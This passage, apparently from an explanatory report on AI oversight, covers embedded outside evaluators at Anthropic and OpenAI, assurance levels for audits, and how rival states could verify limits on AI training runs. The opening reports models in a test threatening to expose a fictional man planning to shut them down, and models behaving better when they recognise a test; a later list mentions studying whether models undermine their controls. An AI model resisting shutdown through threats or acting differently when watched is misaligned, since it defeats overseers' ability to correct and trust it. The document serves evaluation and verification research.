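Evaluators can also exaggerate a danger. In an Anthropic test, models read the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him. The researchers had deliberately closed off the models' other options. A 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute criticised research of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. The researchers reply that extreme cases show what a model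 can do, even if they do not show how often it would do it. That defence is reasonable for safety research, but a rival state could use the same technique to produce a false alarm.

Developers have responded partly by looking beyond what models write. Anthropic's researchers identified internal activity associated with recognising a test in one of their models, and suppressed it. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggested that the ordinary tests had overstated how well it behaved. OpenAI has built tests from past conversations with users, which are harder to tell from real use. It has also brought in Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity, to monitor training runs. These methods reduce dependence on written reasoning, but researchers still have to show that they have found the right internal signals.

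### Rights of access in law

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has sent its first requests for information. Requesting information is the least intrusive of these powers, and it relies on the developer's own answers. Ansari adds that the EU has no independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report.

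Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028. In China, rules in force since August 2023 let officials inspect generative AI services offered to the public. The provider has to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how its algorithms work. These rules do not cover models that a company or the armed forces use only internally, although a rival may worry most about such models.

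### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work in the offices of the companies they examine. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Neither company was legally required to do this.

The negotiations that followed were largely about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported on 5 October that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve the full text of reports.

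On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

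Anthropic compares this arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting company Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that companies that do other significant business with a developer should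 not do this work.

OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, with narrower tasks:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards for successful work.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests of model behaviour.
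- Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

These terms give evaluators much less access than an employee has. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. No outside evaluator can read the company's internal chat messages, where staff might discuss problems that never appear in formal documents.

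Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy to hide things. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also said assessors could ask to interview other employees.

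Developers can usefully grant evaluators the right to describe what they could not check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's account, Apollo can say so publicly. Readers will then know that the account is unconfirmed, though not whether Apollo missed anything important.

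It is too early to say what the two teams will find. If both started when OpenAI announced the programme, Transluce would finish its six weeks at the end of December 2026, and Apollo would finish its four months in March 2027.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | Typical work | What it can find | What it may miss |
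|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of queries to one system, some with safeguards off | Obvious dangerous abilities and failures of safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of tests, interviews and internal documents | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
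| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chips |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may be cheating | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. It roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper two levels several million dollars a year. METR's work at Anthropic appears closest to AAL-2. It can uncover careless safety work but still depends on the company not to hide a model or a training run.

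Auditors can detect cheating on the two-state rule only at the upper assurance levels. At AAL-3, they could report that their accounts of compute showed no undisclosed run above the threshold. But Brundage and colleagues say a very skeptical party would not rely on this finding when the stakes were very high, because it depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended. A rival state would probably want AAL-4.

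AAL-4 auditors cannot assume that the company's records, chips or staff are trustworthy. They would need logs that reveal any alteration and chips that generate proof of what they are running. They would also dismantle sample chips to look for tampering, visit without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Several audit teams would work separately, so that corrupting one would not compromise the whole audit. Unannounced visits and rewards are possible now, but no one has yet shown that chips and logs can be made secure enough to resist a state. Auditors would still depend on the imperfect tests described above to judge a model's behaviour.

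Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if large investments begin soon, though they call the date uncertain. That date looks optimistic for an international agreement. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to build reliable compute meters into their chips, and another four years to get enough of those chips into use. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use by mid-2032 at the earliest.

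Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 audits could eventually verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety. They expect governments to be involved, and auditors may need security clearances and may come from more than one country. Each government would then have to let a rival's experts see more of its leading models than Anthropic currently shows METR.

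## How experts would combine the techniques, and what governments have agreed

No technique described so far can verify a rule on training runs by itself. A power meter can't help if inspectors don't know the building exists, and proof of declared work doesn't rule out undeclared work. Three groups of researchers have worked out how rival states could combine techniques: Scher and Thiergart; Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*; and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*.

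| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | Where AI chips are, whether they are doing a large training run, and whether tests use the right model | Whether declared work took place and kept the rules, and whether any work went undeclared | Rules on any AI computation in a data centre |
| Who checks | International inspectors, helped by national intelligence agencies | The other state or a third party | The member states, through a data centre they build and guard together |
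| What someone must still build | Secure processors beside AI chips, and data centres that both sides trust | Safer chips, network recorders, sensors, and small clusters that both sides trust | Network devices that record commitments, and the shared data centre |
| Time needed | From under a year to five years, depending on the method | Depends on research; methods based on staff could start first | Five years of serious effort |

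The three designs have much in common, but they are not independent. Scher contributed to the Oxford study, as did Miles Brundage, who also worked on the design by Baker and colleagues.

The Oxford design is meant to let a verifier test an operator's work without seeing it. The operator's data centre produces hashes of everything its chips process. Later the operator sends the underlying data to the shared data centre, and the verifier sends its secret tests. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, run the tests and release only the results. The hashes could come from the chips, through confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. They could also come from devices in the network, such as the one Cankaya and colleagues have simulated.

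The groups disagree about which techniques to trust. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could spread quickly because some leading chips already have it. Baker and colleagues expect existing chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, and they calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The extraction of attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors in October 2025 supports their caution. Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about whistleblowers and interviews, which they count as full layers of verification, but Harack and colleagues consider such methods too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

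### An undeclared run in a declared data centre

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims that the verifier has to confirm:

1. The operator did the work it declared.
2. That work kept the rules.
3. The chips in declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The operator has no large undeclared clusters.

An operator that wants to cheat will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose the verifier would catch a violation of any of the first three claims 90% of the time, but would find a hidden cluster only 30% of the time. The operator would then build a hidden cluster, so the agreement would be only 30% reliable. Improving the first three checks to 99% would not raise that figure. Adding a second, independent way of finding hidden clusters, also with a 30% chance of success, would raise it to 51%.

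Each layer in this design is a set of similar methods that covers all four claims, so each could in principle verify the agreement alone. One layer uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices and three rely on people.

Suppose an operator trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 chips in a declared data centre but reports the 100 days of work as inference for customers. The table shows how the six layers apply to this case.

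| Layer | What might reveal the run | What might defeat the layer | What could still catch the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code that ran | Stolen signing keys | Network taps, which do not need those keys |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange during training | Links that have no tap | Sensors on the power supply |
| Sensors | More computation than the declared work needs | A disguise within the margin of error | Network taps |
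| Whistleblowers | A report from an engineer | Loyal or frightened staff | Interviews, in which staff may contradict one another |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | A small, well-rehearsed team | Intelligence agencies |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or an informant | Strict secrecy | Devices in the data centre |

The taps and sensors would probably react first, because they can record continuously. But tapping every link between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, and precise accounting might need millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

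If the operator moved the run to a hidden building, the verifier would have no taps or sensors there to detect it. It would have to depend on records that track chips from the factory, on chips that stop working without a licence, or on insiders reporting the violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A state would choose those 20 for their loyalty, which would lower the chance further, and AI that writes code may let it use even fewer people.

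Staff can also expose sabotage of the technical layers. Someone who worked in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several approvals and that many people in the company would know about the change.

After an alarm, the verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate one site more closely or demand that the operator pause a cluster. To decide who was responsible, Baker and colleagues would look at who reported the violation. A cloud company or host government should usually notice a forbidden run before a foreign verifier does, so its failure to report the run would suggest that it was involved, though less strongly if the run was well hidden from it.

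### When two layers fail together

Extra layers help much less if the same trick defeats several of them. Suppose two layers each miss a hidden run 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if three quarters of each layer's misses are caused by the same false record, both miss it about 15% of the time.

The taps and sensors in the design by Baker and colleagues collect their own readings, but the verifier interprets those readings by comparing them with the operator's declaration. If the operator exaggerates how much computation its inference needs, the verifier may accept extra power use and traffic as normal. The hollow models that Gong and colleagues built show how an operator could support such an exaggeration with valid proofs. Repeating the declared work would help only if the verifier also checked that the work was not padded with unnecessary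 computation.

Techniques that share equipment can fail together. Harack and colleagues suggest running their two approaches in parallel, so that the hashes come from both the chips and the network. That would protect the verifier against a flaw in the chips, but both approaches send their data to the same kind of shared data centre, and an operator that corrupted the tests there could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can also fail together, because both rely on somebody outside a small, loyal team knowing about the run.

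The verifier therefore needs some evidence from outside the operator's own records. It could take the number of chips from factory records, measure the chips' speed itself, and hear from staff in private. To go undetected, a false declaration would then have to agree with all three.

### How ready the techniques are

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms and estimate how long each would take to develop. They describe their ratings as rough and base them on published research and conversations with experts. Later experiments are relevant to several of these ratings.

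| Mechanism | Rating and time, November 2024 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | High, under a year | Weaker if the Super Micro allegations are true, since inspectors accepted replicas |
| Locating chips by reply time | High, 2–4 years | Alpay and Alpay located two cooperative machines, but nobody tried to deceive them |
| Recognising approved work from its power use and other readings | High, under 2 years | Kimpson's detector worked on one chip, but only with sound reference recordings |
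| Repeating part of the declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Karvonen and colleagues made progress with inference; repeating training exactly is still difficult |
| Secure processors beside AI chips | Medium, 2–5 years | Nobody has shown that a complete system can resist a state |

The experiments with power readings are somewhat more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected. They thought an operator might disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of about 20%. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by more than that, and their improved detector still caught nearly all of them. However, Rahman and Tajdari's detector missed one unfamiliar kind of disguise more than half the time. All these tests used a handful of chips, so they are a stronger reason to continue development than to trust the estimated dates.

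Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Cankaya and colleagues were similarly hopeful about demonstrating their network device. But a demonstration would not show that factories could make enough devices or that the devices could resist attacks by a state. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects, then having leading security experts attack the devices, and only then mass-producing them.

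One of the more promising mechanisms limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips answering customers' questions only need to send out text, which is far smaller than the parameter updates that chips have to exchange when training a model together.

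If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token needs 17.6 bits, sending all the tokens takes about 4.5 megabits a second. At that speed, a full update to a trillion-parameter model, stored in two bytes per parameter, would take 41 days to leave the group. A group could still train a model alone, but it would need about six years to perform 10^25 FLOP at the chip speed assumed for the training-run rule.

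Scher and Thiergart rate this mechanism as highly feasible within a year because it uses existing network equipment and inspectors would not have to read any code. But they also note that developers are learning to train with less communication, which would let them work within a tighter limit, and that the limit would interfere with permitted uses that send images or video.

### Can access replace technology?

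Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could verify many agreements soon, even with immature technology, if they allowed enough access. Inspectors could count chips, watch them through cameras and read the code they run. In an emergency, an operator could cut the power to a data centre. This would be easy to verify but would also stop any permitted work there.

Rivals tend to refuse such access. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this, writing that AI code in such a situation could be "some of the most sensitive information a government has". Their argument assumes that the major powers would share the kind of political will the United States had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that even this political will may not be enough if the necessary access would also give the verifier a military advantage.

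The same model partly supports the optimists. A greater shared danger makes an agreement more valuable to both sides. The operator then has more to lose by cheating, so the verifier can accept less access. The verifier also has more to lose by exploiting what it learns, so the operator can safely grant more access. A frightening AI accident could therefore make an agreement possible where it had not been before, but not if one government thought the danger exaggerated or expected a decisive advantage from being first.

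The kind of access the verifier needs also matters. A government might admit inspectors who check network cables long before it admits inspectors who read code. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The shared data centre in the Oxford design is meant to do this, and its technology would greatly reduce what the verifier learned. But the operator would still have to send its real models and data there, trust the new building and the people guarding it, and let foreigners inspect the hardware in its own data centres.

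Harack and colleagues recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections would reveal less. Governments could do this without negotiating with anyone. The researchers also suggest studying data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to secret locations after inspectors had checked them.

### Why rules on research are harder to check

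Even under a limit on training runs, researchers could still find ways to train better models with less computation, so some proposals for halting AI development would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how a verifier could check compliance with such a restriction, but does not settle which research it should cover.

The main difficulty is that useful experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. That is one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for a training run. Eight H100s draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

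Researchers need more chips to find out whether an idea works in a large model, since many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale. To take advantage of this, Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. A secret group could still invent a method, but it could not openly use it in the largest data centres. The review would not help if the group also had a large secret cluster.

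Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Eight deal with covert projects, 12 with declared organisations, five with declared chips and three with preventing the spread of dangerous models or knowledge. Some are familiar from other fields. American financial regulators, for example, pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties they collect, and have paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Others, such as AI that reviews all of a company's research code, would need safeguards against tampering and spying.

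The number of people to watch is fairly small for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, and guesses that making the work illegal would cut the effort to 1–10% of its previous level. But if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project might need only chips and a copy of a capable model, which would make whistleblowers and interviews much less useful. Monitoring researchers also creates a risk that monitoring chips mostly avoids, since a government could use the same powers to suppress legitimate science or political opponents.

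### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. VOA reported that the channel was not yet operating in mid-November. The two governments have also discussed sharing ways of testing models. Later in November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military decisions. TechRadar found no published way to check it.

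None of these steps lets either country confirm the four claims that Baker and colleagues set out. An international inspection body is still only a proposal, which American and Chinese experts made in September.

Sharing test methods could help with verification. If two countries accepted the same test for a dangerous ability, they could judge by a common standard whether a declared model met the rules. Their specialists would also gain experience working together before diplomats had to negotiate inspections, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for the nuclear test ban. Each side would still have to keep some test questions secret.

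The military understanding concerns what Harack and colleagues consider the hardest subject to verify. They judge that states could verify rules on data centres after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons as very limited today and still limited after the same five years, because the devices move around and armed forces will not let a rival inspect them.
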